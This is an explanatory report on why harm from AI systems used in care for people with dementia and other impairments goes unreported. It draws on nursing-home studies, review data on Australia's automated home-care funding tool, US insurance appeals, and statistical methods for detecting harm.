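# Detecting harm from AI systems when the affected people cannot speak up

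## Who cannot report harm, and why it goes unreported

Care-dependent people rely on others for daily needs such as eating, washing or moving. Many can complain when something goes wrong, but some cannot, including people with advanced dementia or severe intellectual disabilities and people who have lost the ability to speak. Care services and regulators learn of much harm from reports, so harm to these people can continue for a long time without anyone in authority knowing.

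Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in the care of people who cannot report harm. It helps set the amount of help they receive, drafts the notes staff keep about them, monitors them for falls and holds conversations with them. It can harm them by leaving something out of a note or failing to sound an alarm, errors that even a healthy person might not notice. Researchers in nursing homes and hospitals have long studied harm that victims do not report, and their results are a reasonable guide to how harm from AI might stay hidden.

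### The people concerned

To report harm, a person has to notice what happened, remember it, understand that it was wrong, communicate it, and reach someone who will listen. Losing one of these abilities can be enough to prevent a report, so a diagnosis alone does not show whether someone can report harm. In *Relatives' experiences with abuse and neglect in Norwegian nursing homes* (Saga, Blekken and colleagues, 2021), a relative of a woman with dementia told interviewers that the woman had tried to explain her bruises but struggled to find the words. Other residents in the study spoke well enough to use a telephone but got no help from staff, so they rang their families and asked them to alert the nursing home.

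The abilities needed to report harm vary from day to day. In dementia with Lewy bodies, alertness can rise and fall within hours, and an infection or a sedative can silence someone who spoke clearly the week before. These abilities also vary with the question, so a resident may say reliably that her hip hurts now but have no idea who moved her last night. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, assessors in England similarly ask whether a person can make a particular decision at a particular time. It is just as useful to ask whether a person can report a particular harm at a particular time.

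Some questions about AI products are hard to answer even for people with mild impairment. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed a woman whose app had told her to contact her family instead of handling a matter herself. She stopped, although she had not fully understood the message. She could describe the event to an interviewer, but it is much less clear whether she could have said if the app was right to stop her.

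### Four ways AI reaches them

The first is by deciding what a person is entitled to. Australia sets levels of funded home care with an automated decision tool, which is software that uses fixed rules or machine learning to turn data about a person into a decision. In England the influence is less direct. For *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, Lacey (2026) gathered views from technology suppliers, sector bodies and a session with 54 people from councils and social care. Contributors described tools, including sensors in the home, that help staff judge whether a person's support is too high, too low or out of step with their routine. They stressed that the aim was proportionate care and that the data might show a person needs more support.

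AI also writes and summarises care records. A transcription tool records a visit, turns the speech into text and often condenses the text with a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. In 2025, 85 British local authorities used one such tool, according to *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026).

The London Borough of Sutton uses fridge sensors and connected kettles to detect changes in a person's daily routine and alert family or carers, according to National Technology News' *Local councils using AI to help with social care*. The procedures in Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) also include sensors and cameras that detect falls.

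Finally, some people with cognitive impairment talk with AI. Dementia Researcher's *Free AI Companion Phones for UK Dementia Research* (2026) announced in November that Amical was lending its screen-free AI companion phones to British researchers who study people living with dementia. In the study by Meng and colleagues, 12 of the 45 people with cognitive impairment already used a conversational product for companionship.

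The output of one use can feed into another. A sensor reading can enter a care note, a summary of the notes can inform a review, and the review can change the person's hours of care. By then, an error made at the start may look like an established fact.

### From harm to action

Between a harm and a remedy lies a chain of steps, any of which can fail:

1. Someone notices that something has happened.
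2. Someone recognises it as harm.
3. Someone traces it to its cause.
4. Someone tells a person who could respond.
5. That person believes the account.
6. Someone records it.
7. Someone acts on it.

The first six links lead to a report that identifies a cause. Let *p*₁ be the share of harms that someone notices, *p*₂ the share of noticed harms that someone recognises as harm, and so on. The reporting rate, or the share of harms reported through a given channel, is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆. If every link holds 70% of the time, the rate is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If the seventh link also holds 70% of the time, about 8% of harms lead to action. The reporting rate would be 53% if each link held 90% of the time, and less than 2% if each held 50% of the time. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured all the links in one setting, but they show how a service can receive reports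 of very few harms even when no single link fails disastrously.

Reports also give a distorted picture of who comes to harm, because every link between a harm and a report has to hold. Suppose that each link holds 90% of the time for the more able half of a home's residents and 50% of the time for the other half. If both halves suffer equal amounts of harm, about 97% of the reports will come from the more able half, and a manager who read only the reports would conclude that the frailer residents were safer.

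### How reports fail in nursing homes

Three Norwegian studies describe these losses from the perspectives of managers, relatives and staff. Conditions for reporting are comparatively good in Norway, where most homes are municipal and the law protects employees from reprisals for reporting incidents. The obstacles found there are therefore unlikely to be limited to badly regulated systems.

Myhre, Saga and colleagues (2020), in *Elder abuse and neglect*, held six focus groups with 28 ward, quality and service managers from 12 nursing homes. They showed the managers a diagram of the relationships in which abuse can occur and asked about their experience. The first group was so unfamiliar with the topic that the researchers gave later groups keywords such as "physical", "financial" and "neglect". With the keywords, the managers gave examples from their own nursing homes. Five of the 11 municipalities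 the researchers approached declined for lack of time, so the sample probably leans towards managers with some interest in the subject.

Saga and colleagues interviewed 16 relatives by telephone in the spring of 2020. They recruited through social media and through other informants, and accepted only relatives who had experience of abuse or neglect in a nursing home. Because everyone in the sample had such experience, the study cannot show how common it is.

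In *Making Neglect Invisible*, Lund, Skolbekken and colleagues (2023) asked 30 nursing staff from 17 nursing homes how they report neglect, 20 in five focus groups and 10 in individual interviews. Partway through, they began presenting written cases and examples of neglect, which brought out themes that open questions had missed. They also sought out former nursing home workers, whom they could reach without going through an institution. Recruitment suffered during the pandemic, and they do not claim to have heard every important view.

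Interviews of this kind cannot put a percentage on any link. They do show, in some detail, what breaks it.

#### Noticing and recognising

Staff can keep a resident from noticing neglect. One family that Saga and colleagues interviewed arrived unannounced before three in the afternoon and found their relative in bed. Staff explained that with the curtain closed, she would not realize it was daytime. Another family member said staff turned off a resident's hearing aids at seven in the evening to make the resident sleepy earlier. Staff can also miss abuse by visitors. A manager in the study by Myhre and colleagues recalled a daughter who liked to be alone with her mother behind a closed door. Staff assumed the two were enjoying themselves until they discovered bruises on the mother.

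People often see the signs of harm but attribute them to something else. Agitation, crying and withdrawal are common in dementia, so they are easy to explain innocently. A relative described a resident who received too little asthma medication, had trouble breathing, and became anxious and agitated as a result. Someone who saw only the agitation could easily have attributed it to her dementia. Bruises are also ambiguous. One manager had clearly seen hand marks on a resident's body, but said that old people bruise easily and that the marks might only mean the resident had resisted care.

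Familiarity has a similar effect. The managers saw aggression between residents as part of nursing home life, and one said "there is a foreseeable risk that this will happen". Another recalled a woman who was often in great difficulty after spending time alone in a room with another resident. The manager had remembered this as an ethical dilemma and began to think of it as an assault only during the interview.

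The way staff understood the word "neglect" kept them from reporting it. Those whom Lund and colleagues interviewed agreed that anything that threatens a resident's life or health belongs in the incident system. But they regarded a missed shower as care still to come, and would put it off until tomorrow or add it to a to-do list. If nobody gave the shower that week, staff saw no particular day on which anyone had neglected the resident, so nobody wrote a report.

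#### Tracing the cause

A fall, a shove from another resident and rough handling by staff can all leave the same bruise. When relatives asked about marks, some were told that another resident was responsible and had no way to check. In *Family carers' involvement strategies in response to sub-optimal health services*, another Norwegian interview study, one participant said they wondered each time they collected their mother from respite care (a short stay that gives the family a break) whether she would be black and blue. Staff were polite but could not explain the injuries. When the participant pressed them on whether they had noticed anything, they said they had but had not reported it. The participant eventually complained to the County Medical Officer.

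#### Telling someone

Studies of complaints about care repeatedly report a fear of retaliation. Most of the relatives in the study by Saga and colleagues were afraid to give negative feedback, though only a few described actual retaliation in the form of worse care. One feared that staff would somehow punish a father who could not speak up about his own needs, and admitted that this sounded paranoid. Residents described the same fear in *Choice on the menu in residential aged care*, an Australian study, and submissions to the country's Royal Commission on aged care attributed it to older people, families and workers. A relative in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Identifying and Managing Comorbid Health Conditions*, which covers a single British nursing home, wanted to prevent further falls but worried about spoiling relations with the staff. Another relative there did complain, the manager responded,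 and the employee concerned eventually left.

People who do not depend on a care home can also fear worse treatment if they complain. Some patients in *PReSaFe*, a study of how patients give feedback on safety, kept quiet for this reason. One said that a ward sister treated her badly on later visits because a nurse had lost her job over the patient's complaint. But not everyone has this fear. In *Challenges to conducting research with older people living in nursing homes*, 15 of 18 residents seemed free to comment on their care, and three were uncomfortable doing so. This finding helps balance studies that recruit only people with grievances, though it covers only residents who were able to take part in an interview.

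Staff have different reasons for staying silent. The nurses and assistants who spoke to Lund and colleagues felt that reporting a colleague was snitching, and they knew they did similar things themselves when short of time. Some disguised criticism as friendly advice, and others raised the matter in general terms at a staff meeting, where the person concerned might not realise it was about them. A few described workplaces where employees filed reports to harass one another, which makes even justified reports look suspect.

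A person who cannot speak needs an informant, meaning a relative, carer or other person who reports on their behalf. Relatives are often the only informants who do not work for the home. If a resident's own complaints and the family's complaints each independently caught 12% of harms, together they would catch about 22%. A resident who cannot complain and has no family has neither route and depends entirely on staff. One of the relatives asked how such residents were supposed to get help, and there is no answer in these studies.

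#### Believing the account

Some residents told staff that an employee had sexually assaulted them. The managers interviewed by Myhre and colleagues said that such statements could be part of the dementia and that the resident might have hallucinated the event. One said they often concluded that nothing had happened, because they knew the residents and some residents often said such things. People with dementia do sometimes have hallucinations and false beliefs, so it can be reasonable to doubt a particular statement, but it is a problem when managers rely on the diagnosis instead of investigating. A few managers remembered cases from long ago that had gone to the police and in which a staff member was convicted.

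The managers found abuse by staff almost unthinkable because they trusted their colleagues and reasoned that people go into care work to help others. Their disbelief affected relatives, some of whom told Saga and colleagues that managers had denied that incidents took place. Many relatives felt that the home had come to regard them as troublesome.

#### Recording it

An incident report is a formal record of a harmful event, filed by the organisation in which it happened. Staff told Lund and colleagues that the system for filing one was slow and complicated. The lack of time that led to the neglect also kept staff from reporting it, and a nurse who stayed late to write a report would not be paid for it. Staff did report falls and medication errors, but they usually did not report unbrushed teeth or an unchanged pad, although these might appear in the daily notes.

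Managers sometimes discouraged reports outright. One nurse said her bosses reprimanded her and her colleagues for filing reports when a resident repeatedly went without showers, because the matter was not serious enough. Staff in these homes therefore gave much of their feedback verbally. Lund and colleagues cite earlier research in which informal feedback worked as well as formal reporting, so this is not always bad for the resident. But verbal feedback leaves no record for anyone who later counts incidents.

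#### Acting on it

Even when a concern is recorded, it may not get a response. Many of the relatives had taken their concerns beyond the staff and the care manager to the County Governor, the state's regional authority, and they said that things mostly did not improve. Managers do follow up some cases. *React and act*, a Norwegian study of how nursing home leaders respond to abuse by staff, found responses directed at the individual employee, the staff group and the organisation. But these leaders associated the word "abuse" mainly with intentional physical acts and sexual abuse, although most of their experience was with restraint, rough handling, psychological abuse and neglect. If managers wait to act until they consider something abuse, they may respond late or never to these more common harms.

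In some surveys, large shares of staff admit to abuse or neglect, so the evidence above is unlikely to describe homes with little harm to report.

### Why harm from AI is harder to trace

If software that summarises a resident's notes or sets her hours of care contributes to harming her, she, her family and her carers may all be unaware that it played any part. She may at least see a carer who handles her roughly.

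The affected person may not know what the AI is doing, or even that she is using it. Contributors to the discussions that Lacey summarised doubted that consent means much when a person is unsure what the AI is doing or relies on the service that asks for consent. *Exploring the use of AI in Adult Social Care*, from IMPACT, a British centre for evidence in adult social care, reports that participants in its discussion groups worried that many people already use AI without knowing it. Even a person who knows about the system may never see its output. Meng and colleagues found that as impairment grew more severe, carers and doctors increasingly read the system's suggestions, decided what to do and told the person the result. One carer said of a man with impairment that they clicked for him and he followed. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) identifies the same dependence on others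 to interpret and act on an algorithm's output. This filtering protects people, since a doctor can reject bad advice, but any bad advice that gets through reaches the person as an instruction from someone they trust.

Carers and social workers often don't know about the harm either. Lacey reports "shadow use", in which staff use AI tools outside formal arrangements, and unclear boundaries between what a person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. A colleague who opens the file later sees one continuous text that doesn't show which is which. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities about transcription tools. Parker, who works at the institute, said that some spent a few minutes checking a transcript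 or summary and others spent hours. The errors they caught included garbled names and false reports that a person had suicidal thoughts. No one knows how many errors they missed, and the councils' own evaluations focused on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care.

Errors of this sort are not rare, at least in prototypes. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a system that drafted care notes from recordings of conversations between staff and residents in Austrian nursing homes. The tests used four mock interactions, then 40 recordings of real care. Every summary contained something useful, but also content that was inaccurate or irrelevant to the record. Some mistakes were incorrect inferences, which are harder to catch than a garbled name because they read like a professional's judgement.

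In an invented case, a care worker records a conversation in which a woman with dementia says she is eating well. In the software's summary, this becomes a statement that she manages her meals independently. A reviewer relies on the summary and removes the help she had at lunch. Over three months she loses weight. Her daughter notices, suspects the kitchen or the staff, and complains about the food. The home records a complaint about catering. Everyone involved has acted reasonably, but the organisation responsible for the software still has no report of harm from it.

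If people trace only one AI-related harm in ten to its cause, and the other five links in the earlier calculation each still hold 70% of the time, the share of harms that end in a report naming the system falls from 12% to under 2%. Some of the other reports, like the daughter's, are filed under the wrong heading, where a search that starts from the harm rather than the system might still find them.

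Some harm cannot be detected from any single case. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) created gender-swapped versions of the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Language models then summarised both versions, so any consistent difference had to come from the model's treatment of gender. Summaries of men by Google's Gemma were more direct and put more emphasis on physical and mental health, while its summaries of women played down their needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the measures. Both models date from 2024, and the results are weak evidence of how newer ones behave. Whichever model is used, a woman who reads her own summary has no male version to compare it with, and neither does her social worker, so even an alert and articulate person could not report this harm.

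Meng and colleagues argue from their interviews that silence from users is weak evidence that a system works well. They interviewed 22 people with mild impairment, 12 with moderate and 11 with severe. Almost all of those with mild impairment complained about their products' safety features, for example that the system demanded family approval for decisions they could make alone. Those with severe impairment made almost no such complaints. The researchers suggest that these people may have used the systems less, expected less of them, had carers who absorbed the frustration, or lost the ability to recognise and express it. One man with moderate impairment said that the limited information would once have made him angry, but that he now found it just right.

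The study's design explains part of the pattern. The researchers interviewed 31 of the 45 people directly. Carers or doctors spoke for the other 14, who included all 11 people with severe impairment. To avoid attributing feelings to people who hadn't expressed them, the researchers then removed or requalified any statement by a carer about the person's inner feelings. This was sensible, but it meant the data could capture almost no dissatisfaction in the severe group. A company that surveys carers about its product, or counts complaints in its app, would have the same problem and be less aware of it.

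Contributors to Lacey's discussions asked for national guidance on several of these matters, including what people need to understand when services use AI. The British government has since published guidance on AI in social care, mainly for local authorities, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *AI in social care* (2026).

### Measuring how well a method finds harm

If reports miss most harm, other methods have to find it, and we need three measures to compare them. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a method finds. Specificity is the share of unharmed people it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are real cases.

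In a hypothetical home with 100 residents, ten have suffered neglect. A reviewer checks everyone's weight records and flags 16 people.

| | Neglected | Not neglected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| No alarm | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The sensitivity is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The specificity is 81 out of 90, or 90%. The positive predictive value is 7 out of 16, or about 44%, so more than half of the alarms are for people who have not been neglected.

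Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the harm is. If the same check covers 1,000 people of whom ten have suffered neglect, it still finds seven of them but raises 99 false alarms among the other 990, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. Harm from one particular AI system may well be this rare or rarer, so investigators need time to go through many false alarms.

A complaints procedure is also a way to detect harm, and its sensitivity is the share of cases that get reported. If that share is 12% and each case is independent, a home where ten residents have been harmed has a little under a 30% chance of receiving no reports. At the rate of under 2% calculated for harm from AI, the chance is about 84%. Silence is even more likely in practice because cases in the same home share managers and a reporting system.

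## What complaints, appeals and incident reports reveal

In March 2026 Australia's aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended the automated decision tool that sets funding for older people's home care by pointing out how few people had asked for a review. Reviews, inquiries and a Senate bill have since produced unusually detailed evidence about the tool, but nobody yet knows how often it is wrong.

### How the Australian tool sets funding

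The Integrated Assessment Tool has set funding levels in Support at Home, Australia's home care programme, since 1 November 2025. A trained assessor visits or phones the older person and enters the answers to a set of questions. An algorithm then classifies the person into a funding level. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes this algorithm as rules-based. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. A second official, the delegate, signs the decision.

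The delegate cannot change the funding level. At a Senate hearing covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a senator asked what the delegate does. Julia Atkinson, a health department official, answered that the delegate makes sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Assessors can also write free text, which the algorithm does not use. Assessors use it later to write a support plan within the funding already set. If an assessor notices something that no coded question covers, writing it down does not affect the person's funding.

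In a small 2022 trial, in which actors played older people, assessors could override the algorithm's output with their own decision. The government removed this option before the tool went live. A log of overrides would have recorded how often assessors disagreed with the algorithm, and about whom. Officials at the hearing could not say how many times delegates had challenged a result.

### The minister's defence and the advocates' reply

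Rae gave his defence in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026). When asked how many complaints the government had received, he said 800 people had requested a review out of 180,000 assessments, or less than half a percent.

His other arguments were better. He said the same rules should apply to everyone, and the department had evidence that previously they had not. Its officials told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs used to get very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20–25% of approved packages were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Regional differences in frailty are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

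Rae also said that waits for an assessment had fallen from as much as ten months to under a month. The audit office put the average wait in October 2025, just before the change, at 53.5 days outside hospitals, so the typical improvement is smaller than his comparison suggests. Finally, he argued that the old system had allocated too much to some people, leaving about $4 billion unspent in their accounts. Some of that money may well have been surplus, but people also leave money unspent when they cannot find a provider, and listeners were texting the programme during the interview to say that they could not find one.

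Advocates replied that the number of reviews reflected how hard it was to get one. In Aged Care Insite's *Minister defends new aged care tool amid rising concerns*, Geoff Rowe, who heads the advocacy service ADA Australia, said that until recently a person had to know the procedure and write to a single office in South Australia within 28 days. Advocates could not write on the person's behalf. Rowe added that many older people belong to what the sector calls "the grateful generation" and accept a poor result. Rae said in the interview that a reassessment cannot reduce anyone's budget, but a family that does not know this may be afraid to ask for one.

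These obstacles are almost impossible to overcome for someone with advanced dementia and no relatives. She would have to understand the classification, realise that it was too low and write a letter within four weeks. She may also have unknowingly contributed to the error by telling the assessor that she cooks every day. An assessor on the phone cannot see an empty fridge and may have only her word to go on. Rae said that a small number of assessments took place remotely, but a department official put the share done by phone at around 24%.

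People who complain can also blame the wrong cause. The interviewer described a man with motor neurone disease whose help had fallen from 14 hours a week to nine and a half after his case went through the new tool. His wife could not get him out of bed alone, so some days he stayed there. When the interviewer suggested that the man's budget had stayed the same while prices rose, Rae agreed that this would be a different problem. If that is what happened, the harm was real but the algorithm did not cause it, and a regulator would have been wrong either to count the case as an error by the tool or to dismiss it because the tool had worked correctly.

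### Why the review figures do not give an error rate

By early June, people had made 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Result changed | 132 |
| Result affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
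| Not accounted for | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

Reviewers therefore changed the result in 132 of the 224 cases that they decided on the merits, or 59%. Neither this figure nor the minister's 0.44% is the tool's error rate, although a critic could present the first as one and people could easily read the second that way.

The 0.44% is the share of assessments that led to a request for review. It leaves out everyone who received a wrong result and did not ask for a review, and it includes people who asked although their result was right. The 59% comes from a small group who thought their result was wrong and completed the process. They probably had much stronger cases than the average person assessed.

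The share of finalised reviews that changed a result also depends on which cases the department closes first. At the time of the Senate hearing, there had been about 800 requests, and officials had finalised 181 reviews and changed 24 results, or 13% of those finalised. By June the share was 22%. Nobody has published the reasons for the 215 withdrawals. Some people may have realised that their result was correct, while others may have given up, gone into residential care or died.

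A decision affirmed on appeal may still be a bad one. If reviewers have to follow the same rules as assessors, they can correct a wrong answer on the form but cannot replace a rule that suits the person badly, so affirming the decision would show only that the tool had worked as designed.

The two figures can be combined to show what is missing. By June there had been 212,549 assessments, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*, so about 0.47% had led to a request. Suppose that 59% of all these requests deserved to succeed. Then about 0.27% of assessments were both wrong and challenged. To get the share that were wrong, we have to divide by the reporting rate, which here is the share of wrong results that lead to a request:

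| Reporting rate | Implied share of results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.27% |
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 27% |

The same review data could therefore come from an excellent tool or a terrible one. Telling them apart requires knowing the reporting rate, which further reviews cannot reveal.

The increase since 2024–25 is somewhat more informative. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in that year, so a larger number of assessments does not fully explain the rise from 170 requests to 989. Either more people got results they thought were wrong, or more of them knew how to object. Press coverage and political campaigning surely helped more people learn how to object, but the figures don't show how much of the rise each explanation accounts for.

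### What a random reassessment would show

The government could measure the error rate directly by reassessing a random sample of people, whether or not they had complained. With 400 people, the 95% margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049,

or about five percentage points. If the reassessment found 60 wrong results, the estimate would be 15%, give or take 3.5 points. That is precise enough to distinguish the rows of the table that matter.

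An experienced clinician would visit each person soon after the original assessment, before their needs changed, and choose a funding level without knowing which level the algorithm had chosen. A second clinician should assess each person independently, because the department's main complaint about the old system was that assessors disagreed with one another. The tool would do badly only if it disagreed with the clinicians more than they disagreed with each other.

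A complex assessment takes up to three hours, so assessing each of 400 people twice would take at most 2,400 hours plus travel. Assessors complete over 40,000 assessments a month, and the government has allocated $18.1 million to review and refine the algorithms, so the cost is hardly an obstacle.

Such a sample would also find people who received too much. They have no reason to ask for a review, so appeals can show the minister only the errors that left people with too little. However, a sample of 400 would contain few people from any small group. If 40 of them had dementia and lived alone, the margin of error for that group would be about 15 percentage points, so the study should deliberately include more of them. It would also have to follow up people who declined or could not be reached, since leaving them out would bring back the bias the sample was meant to avoid.

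### What the inquiries found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in April 2026 and published the results on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and without more transparency it was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. One called for plain explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the rules, and the other called for a body to audit automated decisions.

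The investigation is good evidence that people lacked the means to find and challenge an error, which makes the low number of reviews even less reassuring. It does not show that errors were common, because it did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or estimate how often they were wrong.

In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao reports Senate hearing evidence that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. These accounts are compatible, because a department can test a questionnaire thoroughly and adjust a formula using old data without checking whether the resulting funding meets people's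 needs.

There is reason to expect some errors. The tool combines 11 validated measures, and their error rates compound, according to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*. If each measure were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. This calculation doesn't estimate the tool's error rate, because many of the mistakes would be too small to change anyone's funding level, but it shows that validating each measure separately is not enough.

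Geriatricians found possible faults by examining the tool. In April the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine wrote to ministers, saying that the tool did not capture frailty well enough, under-recognised sensory impairment, missed early nutritional risks and failed to screen properly for elder abuse. People with these problems are among the least likely to complain, so experts who read the tool's questions may find such gaps years before a complaint reveals them.

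Meanwhile, the Senate's Community Affairs References Committee was examining the whole home care programme, including access, prices, hardship and the effects on hospitals and residential care (*Support at Home Program*). In late November the committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) summarises the committee's interim report as finding that flawed scoring delayed care and forced people into hospital or residential care too early. An inquiry that relies on submissions and hearings can establish that this happened to some people, but not easily how many, because its evidence comes mainly from people who come forward.

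The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who oversees the system independently, argues in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that complaints are not enough to protect rights, because they burden vulnerable people and come only after the harm. The Australian Human Rights Commission adds in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) that unequal outcomes from automated tools can be difficult for the people affected to identify or challenge.

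Complaints did change the system, though. A motor neurone disease charity had asked for higher priority for people with the disease, and in June the government gave them a separate assessment pathway. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that a bill to restore the override passed the Senate later that month or soon after, despite the government's opposition, and that the minister promised an oversight mechanism of his own. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 and an independent review of the algorithms to report in the first half of that year.

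Motor neurone disease progresses fast, so a mistake about how urgent a case is soon becomes obvious, and many people who have the disease can still explain what is happening to them. Complaints are good at revealing this kind of fault. People are much less likely to campaign about a slow decline in someone who cannot describe it.

### How much harm is compatible with no reports

Suppose a service has received no reports at all. If each harm independently leads to a report with probability *r*, the chance of no report after *n* harms is

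(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

With a reporting rate of 5%, the chance of silence after 58 harms is 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%. After 59 it is 4.9%. So at the conventional 95% level, zero reports can rule out 59 harms or more but is compatible with any number up to 58. For other reporting rates the limits are:

| Reporting rate | Most harms compatible with zero reports |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 12% | 23 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 2% | 148 |

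When the reporting rate *r* is low, the upper limit is roughly 3/*r*, though the true number may still be zero. The limit grows without bound as *r* approaches zero, so when the affected people never report, the absence of reports gives no information about how many were harmed.

The calculation optimistically assumes that harms go unreported independently of one another. Suppose that in half of all care homes each harm has a 10% chance of leading to a report, while in the other half managers discourage reports so effectively that there are none. The average rate is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen home reports nothing after 58 harms is now just over 50%, instead of 5%. That chance would hardly fall over a longer period with more harms, because half the homes would still report nothing.

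Incident reports can also undercount harm, and the organisation that files them may be the one at fault. Researchers have found serious falls in hospital claims that US nursing homes had left out of their reports. Reports may also omit the role of an AI system. If a fall detector fails to sound and a resident lies on the floor all night, staff will probably file a report about a fall. Unless they also record whether a monitoring system was in use and whether it raised an alarm, the report will not help anyone looking for faulty detectors. Adding these questions to the form would take little effort and would make the reports staff already file much more useful.

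### Appeals against insurers in the United States

American data show the same pattern on a far larger scale. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide public health insurance, mostly to people over 65. They often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that the plans denied 3.2 million requests in full or in part in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of these denials, and the insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

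Multiplying the two shares shows that insurers reversed a little under 10% of all denials. That rate is hard to reconcile with a careful process, even though some reversals follow new paperwork from the doctor rather than a mistake by the insurer. But nobody appealed 88% of the denials, so we don't know how many of those were justified. Most may have been, if patients appealed only when they had a good case, or they may have been nearly as bad as the ones insurers reversed.

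The American appeal rate looks much higher than the Australian one partly because the two rates have different denominators. KFF counted appeals as a share of denials, whereas Rae counted requests as a share of all assessments, including those of people who got everything they needed. In the United States, a patient's doctor can also file the appeal, which helps people who could not do it themselves.

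Algorithms' contribution is harder to determine. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a US Senate subcommittee on investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay, rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating parts of its review process in those years. The timing is suspicious, but tighter criteria applied without any software could also have raised the rate.

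Patients' families sued the parent company, UnitedHealth, in 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the program had a 90% error rate, based on the share of appeals that patients won, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On these figures, about 0.18% of denials were reversed, and the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from that to almost 100%. UnitedHealth replied that the program does not make coverage decisions. It is well established that insurers used predictive tools in this area and that many denials were reversed on appeal, but not how many wrongful denials the tools caused.

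### Pooling reports about AI

A single report rarely shows whether an AI system made a random mistake or treats a whole group badly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting anyone who deals with a particular AI system report problems to a shared database, which analysts would search for patterns as reports accumulate. Drug and vaccine regulators have long collected reports of side effects in this way.

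In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Dai and colleagues developed a statistical test for such a database. It compares a group's share of the reports, *s*, with its share of the people who use the system or are subject to it, *μ*. The analyst picks a factor *β*, such as 1.5, and tests the hypothesis that *s* is no greater than *βμ*. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the analyst concludes that the group is over-represented by more than that factor.

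Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who runs an ordinary test after each of them will sooner or later get a false alarm. A sequential test avoids this. One version works like a series of bets against the hypothesis. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each report by

1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*),

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the size of the bet. If the hypothesis is true, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst looks. When testing ten groups at once, the analyst can keep the overall risk at 5% by waiting for a score of 200.

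Suppose 20% of a telephone companion's users have hearing loss, and it harms them four times as often as other users. If harms to both groups are reported at the same rate, users with hearing loss will file half of the reports. With *β* = 1.5 and *λ* = 1, each of their reports multiplies the score by 1.7 and every other report multiplies it by 0.7. The score will typically reach 20 after about 34 reports, or 200 after about 61. When Dai and colleagues applied their method to data on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data originally needed to identify them.

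The trouble starts when groups report at different rates. The over-representation that the test measures is the product of two things:

*s*/*μ* = (relative rate of harm) × (relative reporting rate).

If users with hearing loss are four times as likely to be harmed but only a quarter as likely to report it, they file 20% of the reports, the same as their share of users, and their extra risk does not show up. If they are an eighth as likely to report harm, they file 11% and appear safer than average. A group that suffers no extra harm but complains readily can set off a false alarm.

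A high *β* gives some protection against false alarms. If the analyst knows that harmed people in any group report at most 1.5 times as often as harmed users overall, then a group whose share of reports is more than 1.5 times its share of users must be harmed more often than average. But no choice of *β* will detect harm to a group that files almost no reports. Pooling is most useful for comparing people who can all report about equally well, and the absence of an alarm does not show that anyone else is unharmed.

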